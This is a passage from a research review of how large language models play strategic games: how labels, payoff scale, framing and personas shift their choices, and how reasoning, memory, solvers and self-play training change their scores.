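The simplest way to redescribe a game is to change its names and positions. Kingston and colleagues tested this relabelling in five games. In every game but Dark Hex, it moved at most 21% of Qwen's probability from one action to another, 38% of OLMo's and 19% of Mistral's. In Dark Hex, where they could relabel only part of the game, it moved 60% of Qwen's probability, 100% of OLMo's and none of Mistral's.

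A model that favours option "A" may be favouring the letter or the first position in the list. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested this by listing B before A, and the extra probability stayed with the letter A. In Foster's even-odds game, however, Gemma 4 always chose the action listed first when it played as Row.

The same researchers also replaced the card numbers 1 to 20 with the letters A to T in their larger version of Kuhn poker. Their probes still estimated the opponent's card about as well as before. Labels therefore seem to affect which actions these models choose more than what they infer about hidden cards.

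A model's preference for one letter can easily be mistaken for a strategic trait. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the cooperative action in the Prisoner's Dilemma was always labeled A and always listed first, so a model that favored the letter A or the first option would have looked cooperative. The researchers acknowledge that this question is unresolved because they didn't repeat the main experiment with the labels swapped.

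The order in which options are listed can also help players coordinate. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models, each playing a copy of itself, on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of familiar matrix games. GPT-5.1 generated the scenarios, and the researchers kept only those it also rated as realistic and correctly structured. In 180 of the scenarios, the two copies had to choose the same option without communicating. They did so about 85% of the time when the payoffs were shown, but shuffling the options lowered that rate by 10.5 percentage points. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

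Choosing the first option is a sensible rule when both players see the same list, but not when each sees it in its own random order. A model that relied only on position would have fallen to 50% with the lists shuffled, so the models must mostly have used the content of the options.

### Payoff size

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of payoff size. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, described as a criminal interrogation. If both cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. A lone defector got no penalty and the partner got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

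The players knew when the game would end. If both cared only about their own penalties and reasoned backward from the last round, they would defect in every round, however the penalties were scaled. Few people play that way, but any strategy based only on the relative size of the penalties should also stay the same at every scale.

Each prompt was in one of five languages and told the player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". With ten repetitions of every combination, the experiment covered 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns give the cooperation rate of players told to be cooperative minus that of players told to be selfish, in percentage points.

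| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, other eight scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Ten rates would differ somewhat by chance even if the scale had no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap between the highest and lowest rates each time. Even Claude's gap of 8 points was larger than nearly all the gaps from the shuffled data.

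The models' cooperation changed in different directions as the stakes rose. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. When Han and colleagues averaged all five models, these changes partly cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 15 points, smaller than the gap for three of the individual models. An average over several models can therefore hide most of this sensitivity.

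Noisy decision-making doesn't explain Grok's results, because a logit player would choose almost at random when the penalties were tiny, whereas Grok mostly defected. Han and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the unusual form of small decimals. Numbers such as 0.06 are less common in training text and split into tokens differently. The largest changes did come at or below the original stakes, but the experiment changed the numbers' size and appearance together. Writing the same amount in two units, such as $0.06 and 6 cents, would help separate the two effects.

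At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the persona prompt told them to be selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at the larger scales too. Han and colleagues don't identify a cause. The models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police, although the prompt called the actions only Option A and Option B. That wouldn't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini as the scale increased.

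Effects this large are not universal. Across Kingston and colleagues' games, scaling the payoffs shifted an average of 12% of Qwen's probability between actions, 8% of OLMo's and 2% of Mistral's. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes an earlier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma test, in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played in English and Vietnamese. Kingston and colleagues describe the effects in that test as inconsistent across models.

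### Friends, executives and defence ministers

Work on presenting the same game through different stories began with *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024). Lorè and Heydari tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four two-by-two games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperation is dominant; the Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice; and Snowdrift, also called Chicken, in which each player does best by making the opposite choice.

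Lorè and Heydari presented each game in five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a negotiation over environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends seeking a compromise. They collected 300 replies for every combination of model, game and setting. The models had room for only a few words, so they answered with little or no written reasoning.

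The table compares cooperation rates in the business and friends settings. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimated them from Lorè and Heydari's published charts and ran no new trials, so the figures are approximate and add no independent evidence.

| Game | GPT-3.5: business, friends | GPT-4: business, friends | Llama 2: business, friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
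| Snowdrift | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

In the friends setting, GPT-4 switched from never cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to almost always cooperating. In the other settings, its choices depended much more on the game, and it cooperated in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight but defected in the other two. Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 gave more weight to the game than to the setting, and that GPT-3.5 did the reverse. The second conclusion is weak because neither the game nor the setting explains much of what GPT-3.5 did. In their statistical analysis, the contributions of all the games and settings add up to only 0.05 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4.

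Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues turn such comparisons into a robustness score,

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\pi_b,\pi_s)}{\log 2},$$

where $\pi_b$ and $\pi_s$ are the model's action probabilities in the business and friends settings. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

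Averaged over the four games, the published robustness scores are 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 0.65 for GPT-4. These scores include a 30% reduction of every effect, chosen for caution rather than estimated from the data. Without it, the scores are about 0.95 and 0.50. But GPT-3.5 was not the better player, since it usually defected even in the Prisoner's Delight. Interpreting a robustness score therefore also requires a measure of how well the model plays.

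*GT-HarmBench* tests newer models and makes a different comparison. In one of its Prisoner's Dilemmas, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The story describes in words how each outcome compares with the others. Models cooperated 47% of the time on average in these stories, ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the same stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, choices that fitted an equilibrium rose by 7.7 points on average, and choices that gave the players the highest combined payoff fell by 10.6 points. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, since the overall score varied by only about 1.6 points across repeated runs of the original test. The fall in choices with the highest combined payoff came mainly from the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and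 two small open models, which made 15 to 30 points fewer of them. These choices hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro or Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. Most of these models can evidently find the dominant action, so their cooperation in the stories is poor evidence that they misunderstood the incentives. It is equally poor evidence that they would cooperate if given the same choice as a table of numbers.

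Describing outcomes as gains or losses has had mixed effects. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is the item's full value to the bidder. Models underbid by an average of 2.67 with the ordinary description, 3.44 when the description emphasised losses and 2.51 when it emphasised gains. These differences were small and inconsistent between models. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), by contrast, loss framing made a simulated trading agent 15 points more likely to go along with another bank's request.

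### Personas, languages and the record of past rounds

A persona describes the character that the model should play. Changing its layout without changing its content should make no difference. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in May 2026 in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* and found a gap of 76 points in GPT-5.2's cooperation. They published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, that October.

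Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each had a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table, and ran 30 games for each format with matching random seeds. In other versions, they kept the paragraph and changed the description of the game or the record of earlier rounds. The results table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

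| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the game was described in a paragraph and in 23% when it was described in a bulleted list. The 95% interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points, so 30 games were enough to show that the effect is very large.

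But Ye and colleagues changed slightly more than the layout. The paragraph version mentions staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, while the list version gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line. That could make competition seem more important. A stricter test would keep every word and change only the line breaks. Even so, few researchers would expect these two versions to produce such different games.

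The effect was larger when GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself. Against four fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, the same change of layout changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points. A fixed program doesn't read the persona, whereas both copies do, and each can then respond to the other's defections. The effect was also larger against copies for Claude and Gemini, but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek.

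The three descriptions of the game are not fully equivalent. The standard version names the Prisoner's Dilemma and calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version replaces defection with exploiting the other person for personal gain. The third calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier", although a defector always earns at least 1 and a cooperator can earn nothing. If a model cooperated more under the third description, this misleading account of the risks might be the reason.

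The researchers presented the record of past rounds either as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics. These changes made little difference for GPT-5.2 and no clear difference for the other models. Gemini's 13.8-point difference could be a real effect, but the experiment was too small to tell.

A good translation should also preserve a game. Han and colleagues found that the gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others. English produced the largest gap for four of the five models. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the results as penalties and then told the players to maximise their reward, a contradiction the researchers had reproduced from the existing prompts. The wording was constant within each language, so comparisons between payoff scales in one language aren't affected, but differences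 between languages may come from the faulty prompts.

### When the story is part of the game

The main objection to these tests is that a story can change what a player has reason to care about. If the other player is a friend, it is reasonable to care what happens to them. The numbers in the prompt are then only part of the payoff, so changing the story changes the game.

Suppose a suspect values the partner's reward at $w$ times its own, with rewards of three minus the years served. If the partner stays silent, silence is worth $2 + 2w$ and testifying is worth 3. If the partner testifies, silence is worth $3w$ and testifying is worth $1 + w$. Silence is better in both cases when $w$ is above 1/2, meaning the suspect cares more than half as much about the partner's reward as about its own. GPT-4's switch from defection to cooperation could therefore be the right decision for a player who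 cares that much about a friend.

People, like the models, respond to how a game is described. Lorè and Heydari cite research in which people made different choices in the same game depending on whether its description evoked Wall Street or a community. Whether this behaviour is useful in a model depends on the application. It may suit a researcher who wants to imitate people, but it is a weakness in an agent whose opponent can write the description.

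The objection also doesn't apply to every change. GPT-4 sometimes justified cooperating with a friend by the value of a long-term relationship. It could reasonably have added concern for the friend to the stated payoffs, but planning for later meetings contradicted the prompt's rules.

*GT-HarmBench* is especially open to the objection. Its stories mention moral and diplomatic harm, public fear and the risk of accidents, and a model might give these more weight than they have in the numerical payoffs. Adding the payoffs can also resolve real uncertainty about how good or bad each outcome is. The 7.7-point and 10.6-point shifts show that behaviour depends on how the choice is presented, but they don't show which presentation produced the mistake.

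The objection hardly applies to arbitrary labels or the order of options, because a player can't infer what anyone values from the letter A. The exception is a coordination game, where a shared label or position can help the players coordinate their choices. The objection does apply to words such as "Exploit", because they express a judgement of the action.

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number usually shouldn't change a player's choice, but it could if the player has a fixed dislike of betrayal that doesn't grow with the penalties. In a single round with Han and colleagues' penalties, defecting saves 2 points if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. A player willing to give up 10 points to avoid betraying someone should cooperate when the penalties are less than 2.5 times the original and defect when they are more than 5 times. This player has a good reason to respond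 to scale, but it cooperates at small stakes and defects at large ones, while Grok defected at small stakes and cooperated at large ones.

Han and colleagues add that changing the stakes usually affects people only modestly and tends to push them in the same direction within a game. The models' shifts were sometimes much larger and went in different directions, so imitation of human behaviour can explain them only partly, at best.

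The layout of a persona and of the game history also carries no information about the players' values, provided the wording is the same. Translations should be neutral too, once someone has checked that they state the same goal. But changing a persona from cooperative to selfish instructs the model to behave differently, so the result that needs explaining is that some models did the opposite of what they were told.

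Ye and colleagues propose that researchers decide in advance which changes are part of the question. Someone studying friendship would expect a story about friends to matter, and should limit their conclusions to the situations they tested. A result that depends on bullet points shouldn't be presented as a finding about friendship. To keep the amount of testing manageable, they suggest testing the changes most likely to affect the particular claim, and testing several families of models before generalising. Testing several families matters a great deal here, because in their May experiment the layout change that moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 points moved DeepSeek V3.2's by only about 1.

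## What tools, memory and training repair

Researchers have tried to correct these weaknesses by giving models more time to reason, notes from earlier games, outside programs or further training. Scores often rise a lot, but not always because the LLM plays better. With some of these methods, another program chooses the move, and the LLM only passes it on or takes no part in the game.

| Remedy | Main step it repairs | What chooses the move |
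|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Looking ahead and calculating | The LLM |
| Prompted workflow | Calculating in the right order | The LLM |
| Random-number tool | Mixing | A random draw, with probabilities set by the LLM |
| Memory of past games | Judging positions | The LLM |
| Written expert guidance | Reading the state, judging positions | The LLM, from a list that a program has shortened |
| Solver calls | Belief and calculation | The solver |
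| LLM-written code | Tracking the state, looking ahead | A search program |
| Further training | Varies with the training | The retrained LLM |

Failure to randomize correctly is the easiest weakness to repair. In Foster's experiments, a random-number tool was enough for models to play a stated mixed strategy, although some rarely used the tool when it was optional.

### Longer and more structured reasoning

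Longer reasoning mainly helps with calculation, and the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly. In Rada and Lisý's tic-tac-toe tests, GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 84.3% of the time at medium effort, 11 points more than at low effort, using about 2,500 extra tokens per move. High effort used another 3,700 tokens per move but added only 4 points, a gain that could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini gained 13 points from its first 400 extra tokens and 3.5 points from the next 1,100.

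Reasoning also greatly reduced GPT-5.4's poker losses, but it didn't get Foster's models to mix.

A workflow prompt lists the steps the model should take. Hua and colleagues proposed such workflows for negotiation games in *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024). For a payoff table, the prompt might instruct the model to find its best response to each of the opponent's actions, look for a dominant action, and then do the same for the opponent. This can stop a model from skipping a step, but the model still has to calculate each step correctly and act on the result.

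Prompts that focus a model on the other player have had mixed results. GPT-4 began taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes when Akata and colleagues had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own. But when Sobotka and colleagues added decoded beliefs about the opponent to the prompt, their models' payoffs did not consistently rise.

### Notes from earlier games

Rada and Lisý built REAPER, a program that lets a language model learn from its own games without changing its weights. REAPER stores past moves and shows the model the relevant ones when it plays again.

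The main difficulty in learning from past games is deciding which moves deserve credit or blame. If a tic-tac-toe player makes a sound opening move in the centre but later loses by failing to block a line, a simple memory labels every move with the result of the game and so records the opening as a mistake. REAPER instead has the model review each finished game and judge, for each move, whether it was sound at the time and whether it helped or hurt the result.

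On later turns, the software finds the eight stored cases most similar to the current position and shows them to the model as examples to copy or mistakes to avoid. After every 20 learning games, the model condenses its reviews into about twenty general rules. These rules must not refer to particular positions, so they can help in new ones.

Rada and Lisý tested REAPER with GPT-5 nano at medium effort against a perfect tic-tac-toe opponent, where a draw is the best possible result. Each of the ten runs repeated a cycle of 20 learning games and 50 test games five times. An agent with the simple kind of memory ended up drawing 81.8% of its test games, and REAPER 86.8%. An agent with move-by-move reviews but without the rules drew 82.6%, so most of the improvement depended on the rules. By the end, REAPER also wrote fewer tokens per move than the same model answering a single prompt.

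For comparison, GPT-5 nano with a single prompt at high effort drew 76 of 100 games, so past experience seems to have helped more than extra reasoning. But REAPER played the same opponent in learning and testing, and tic-tac-toe has few positions, so it had probably seen many of the test positions before. The results therefore don't show that the model became better at looking ahead.

REAPER's memory would also have to change for poker. It stores each move under the current position, which is enough when both players can see everything. In poker, the value of a call depends partly on how the opponent has bet, so the memory would need to include the history of the hand. Rada and Lisý leave larger games and hidden information for later work.

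The researchers tried to make the memory more general by having a model describe each position in words before searching, so that different notations for the same position would match. This failed because the model's descriptions of identical positions varied, so the search missed some stored cases that it had always found using the raw text.

### Expert guidance for poker

*PokerSkill* describes a program that labels the hand, the shared cards and the sequence of bets, then adds only the relevant parts of an expert-written guide to the LLM's prompt. The guide covers 12 situations before the shared cards appear, about 60 later betting sequences and 23 classes of hand.

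Accurate labels should prevent some basic errors. In one hand with a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours among the shared cards, but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

The program also limits how far a hand can go. Each hand has one budget for betting and another for calling, and earlier bets use them up:

$$B_{\text{left}} = B(h,c) - \sum_t w(a_t).$$

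Here $B(h,c)$ is the starting budget for hand class $h$ in context $c$, and $w(a_t)$ is the weight of each earlier bet, which grows with the bet's size relative to the pot. A player who has paired the highest shared card can typically bet in two rounds and call in three, while a player with a middling pair can call in only one or two. The program uses the remaining budget to list a few reasonable actions, and the LLM chooses one.

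The table gives luck-adjusted scores against GTO Wizard AI in bb/100, with 95% margins.

| Player | Plain prompt | With the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 4.9 | −5.7 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | −8.0 ± 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 5.5 | −8.7 ± 12.5 |
| Rules with no LLM | – | −13.2 ± 3.7 |

The player with no LLM took the first action on the program's list, yet it lost no more than GPT-5.5 did with a plain prompt. Much of the strength therefore comes from the human experts who wrote the guide. GPT-5.5 also contributed, because its lead over the rules alone is unlikely to be chance. The two Claude models' leads over the rules could be chance, as could Opus 4.7's improvement over its own plain prompt.

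*PokerSkill* describes the method as free of training and solvers. No solver runs during play, but the experts had studied solver results for years, and the guide lists how often equilibrium play takes each action before the shared cards appear. It's unclear whether the guidance makes a model harder to exploit, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. An opponent who had read the public guide could predict which actions the program would allow.

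### Using a solver

Dai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, access to poker solvers through a single interface. The model begins its reasoning, then sends a query about the hand and receives the solver's action, the hand's chance of winning and the hands the opponent might hold. It then completes its explanation and states an action. During training, it earned rewards for making usable queries and for choosing the same action as the solver.

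Over 100 games against each of four conventional poker programs, the untrained model lost an average of 73 chips per opponent in Leduc poker and 122 in limit hold'em. After training on solver examples, it lost 41 and 78 when playing without the solver. When it could use the solver, it won an average of 7 and 45 chips, though it still lost 3 to CFR+ in Leduc and 5 to DeepCFR in limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues attribute these small losses to occasional errors in calling the tool, but bad luck could explain them just as well.

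These scores mostly measure how reliably a small model can operate a solver. That may be all a user needs, but the approach only works if someone has already solved the game well enough and the query describes the situation correctly. The model's explanations also received near-perfect marks, which is unsurprising since it can quote the solver's figures.

An LLM can also help a solver with a game that is too large to solve directly. Poker solvers often sort similar hands into groups and play every hand in a group the same way. Sorting by average strength can put a pair and an unfinished flush in the same group, although the next card may change the flush's value much more. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had an LLM read the rules and propose several features for comparing hands, such as how close each is to the best possible hand. The LLM scored every hand from 0 to 1 on each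 feature, a standard clustering program formed the groups, and CFR computed the strategy.

In two hold'em endgames, this reduced exploitability by up to 62% compared with grouping by expected hand strength. Li and Huang also invented a betting game about rovers crossing different terrain. The method beat a simple ranking of the rovers in that game, so the LLM wasn't only repeating poker advice from its training data. The LLM made none of the betting decisions in either game.

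### Programs written by language models

According to Rada and Lisý, the LLM in *Code World Models* (2025) writes a program that represents the game, and a separate planning algorithm uses that program to choose moves. This addresses the problem of LLMs losing track of pieces, seen in Connect Four and chess, because correct code records every piece's position accurately. But a mistake in the code can affect every game.

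Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash write the search method itself. The LLM proposed changes to a tree-search program, and software tested the new versions on 50 games and built on the more successful ones. The LLM also wrote advice for each game, including estimates of which moves and positions were good, but it took no part in playing the games. A typical run tested about 6,400 programs and would cost around $5,400 at public prices.

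The new search methods did well in unfamiliar games. Across 19 games left out of development, they ranked above PUCT, a standard form of MCTS, in 62%. But specialised engines at their middle and top settings beat them in nearly every game. In chess, the new programs scored no more than 7% even against entry-level settings.

Li and colleagues measured exploitability almost exactly in three small games with hidden information. They estimated each program's strategy from repeated searches, then computed exact best responses to it. The table shows the average shortfall per player, in each game's payoff units, with 1,000 simulations per move.

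| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| PUCT | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| LLM-written search | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| The same, with LLM-written move and position estimates | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, with an LLM-written belief module as well | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR after 100 rounds | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

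The LLM-written search reduced exploitability by 27% in Kuhn poker and 37% in Leduc, but made no clear difference in Liar's Dice. Even the best version in each game was at least nine times as exploitable as CFR after 100 rounds. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the search programs, because the developers selected them for winning games rather than for low exploitability.

The belief module was meant to infer hidden cards from the opponent's actions. Averaged over all the settings Li and colleagues tried, it lowered exploitability by 0.008 in Kuhn poker but raised it by 0.059 in Leduc and 0.021 in Liar's Dice. They suggest that a worst-case opponent can deceive it. For example, an opponent holding a Jack can easily bluff a program that treats a bet as a sign of a King. A belief based on an opponent's usual behaviour can work well against that opponent, but an opponent who knows how the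 program forms it can exploit it.

### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness alone can make a large difference, as Rada and Lisý found while building REAPER. They first adapted Memento, an existing memory system for answering questions and using tools. This version never drew a game of tic-tac-toe, mostly because it made invalid moves or produced messages that the software couldn't read. They then required a strict message format, removed duplicate memories and balanced the examples of success and failure. These changes produced the simple-memory agent and raised the draw rate from zero to 81.8%, compared with a gain of 5 percentage points from REAPER's reviews and rules.

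The poker guidance in *PokerSkill* improved the three models' scores by 7.5 to 12.4 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). With plain prompts, the best and worst models were only 7.2 bb/100 apart, so giving the guidance only to the worst could have put it ahead of the best. Models are therefore easier to compare with a standard harness, though an adapted one gives a better idea of what a model can do after careful engineering.

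### Training through self-play

In self-play, a model plays against itself, and training makes the replies that led to good results more likely. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Because the model played both sides, its opponent improved as it did.

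The model received a reward $R$ of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because one seat may have an advantage, the researchers compared each reward with a running average $b_{G,p}$ for that game and seat:

$$A = R - b_{G,p}.$$

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a score of 0.4 and the second player averages −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Training therefore gives the first player less credit for winning, because moving first makes it easier to win. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves.

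The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percent. The last three games were not part of the training.

| Game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Base model after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| Simple negotiation | 15.6 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| Snake | 7.8 | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| Pig | 0.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
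| Average | 18.7 | 57.6 | 59.5 |

The rise from 18.7% to 59.5% exaggerates how much strategy the model learned. Before training, it won less often than a random player at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, so it probably gained a lot just by learning to give usable replies. The instruction-tuned model is a better comparison. The self-play model finished only 2 points ahead on average, and 13 points behind in negotiation, one of the games it had practised. The 99.8% win rate at Pig is also suspicious, because no player should win a dice game that often against a competent opponent. Gemini must have played very badly or often failed to give a valid move.

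Self-play also raised the base model's average on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics and science, from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model already trained in reasoning improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases transfer from games to mathematics. The second model may have gained less because it had already learned many of these habits from ordinary reasoning training.

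Dai and colleagues found that self-play could make a model worse at poker. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 5,000 examples of actions chosen by a solver, then used self-play with a reward based only on the result. In Kuhn poker, the model's average result against conventional programs and other LLMs rose from a loss of 29 chips to a gain of 11. In Leduc, its average loss grew from 48 chips to 73. When the researchers instead rewarded each action using a solver's regret values, the model gained 17 chips in Kuhn and lost 10 in Leduc. It is hard to tell from the final result of a Leduc hand which bet was a mistake, especially when luck affects who wins.

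In theory, ordinary self-play training may also leave a model easy to exploit, even after many games. CFR approaches equilibrium only through its average strategy, whereas ordinary self-play keeps the latest version of the model.

Training can also improve a model's explanations without improving its play. In Leduc, the self-play model's score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.89 out of 2, although it lost more chips than before. Its factual accuracy barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.88, so the solver examples had evidently taught it to explain its bets like a professional but not to get the facts right.

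Later methods try to give the model more useful feedback. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) estimates a reward for each step of a game. In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) train a model to include the other players' reasoning in its own, and report an average improvement of 22.1% across several games. *MARSHAL* (2025) adds cooperative games and reports that the skills carry over to systems in which several LLMs work together. It trains only on two-player games, and its researchers expect larger groups to be considerably harder.

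### Whether training on one game helps in another

Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, tested how far training on one matrix game carries over to others. They used 49 open models with at most 3 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of every model for each of 15 games. Each copy saw 20,000 examples with varying payoffs and learned to answer with a single letter, drawn according to the equilibrium probabilities. They then tested every copy on all 15 games. The prompts never named the game, and the letters and their order were random.

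They measured error as the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the equilibrium probabilities. The transfer score is

$$\log\frac{E_{\text{before}} + c}{E_{\text{after}} + c},$$

where the two errors are for the same test game before and after training on another game, and $c$ is a small constant that keeps tiny errors from dominating. A positive score means that the training helped.

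The combination of training game and test game explained 77% of the variation in transfer, while the choice of model explained 3%. Two properties of the games helped predict transfer, even for a game left out of the fitting: how much the equilibrium requires a player to randomize, and how much the best response depends on what the opponent does.

Training transferred especially well among the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise, in all of which defection is dominant. It did not transfer meaningfully between these games and Harmony, where cooperation is dominant. Caiata and colleagues explain that training had taught self-interest in the first three games and cooperation in Harmony.

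But the prompts didn't label any action as cooperative or selfish. A model that had learned to look for a dominant action could have used that method in all four games, so these models must have learned something narrower. One possible shortcut is to consider only the outcomes in which the players choose differently, and pick the action that has the higher payoff there. This gives the right answer in the first three games but not in Harmony.

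The games that helped most on average were Chicken, the Entry Game and Pure Coordination, but this may not reflect better strategic reasoning either. When a game had several equilibria, the mixed one counted as the correct answer, so most of the 15 games called for some mixing. In Pure Coordination the answer is always an even split, which a model can learn without reading the payoffs. An even split is also a safe guess under this scoring, because when one of two actions is always correct, it has an error of 0.25, compared with 1 for certainty in the wrong action.

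These models are very small and had no chance to reason before answering, so larger reasoning models may generalise better. Training can teach even small models a broader method, as in Nie and colleagues' work, where the method carried over to larger payoff tables.

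## From game scores to negotiation, markets and other real uses

Some companies already let LLMs bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Game scores can help someone choose a model for this kind of work only if skill in the tested games carries over to other games, holds up against an opponent who adapts, and still works when the other side can say anything it likes.

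Researchers don't seem to have compared models' game scores with how well the same models later bargain or trade for real people, though they have tested some of the steps in between. Skill carries over between games, at least on average over many of them, but there is much less evidence for the other steps.

### From one game to another

Caiata and colleagues found that training a small model on one matrix game often didn't help it in another. However, a ranking based on many games can predict how models will do in a new one. The best evidence comes from *GENSTRAT*, which generates two-player betting games with new rules. It ranked 12 models on 50 of these games, used the results to predict how most of them would do in ten new games, and then ran the matches. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ranking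 also predicted results in a market game where players repeatedly compete to sell a product (0.78) and in a negotiation over a four-part contract where each side's values are private (0.82).

Models that do well in the betting games might simply be better at everything, so the researchers controlled for the models' scores on LMArena, the chatbot leaderboard. Results in the betting games still predicted the pooled results of six new games, with a partial correlation of 0.90. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because only ten models took part.

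These correlations also depend heavily on the gap between strong and weak models. Llama 3.3 70B came last in both the betting games and the market, which raises the correlation but doesn't help with choosing between two leading models. Among the five frontier models that played the market game, the rank correlation between the published betting and market scores is only 0.1. GPT-5.4 was second of the five in the betting games and last in the market. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the betting scores alone are not a good basis for choosing between them.

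In the negotiation, the ranking predicted what a model earned for itself better than what the two sides gained together (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models made the basic error of accepting deals worth less to them than walking away.

A single game is a much less reliable guide. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which repeats an earlier negotiation benchmark, reports that GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B did worst in the second of three negotiations, while GPT-4 did worst in the first.

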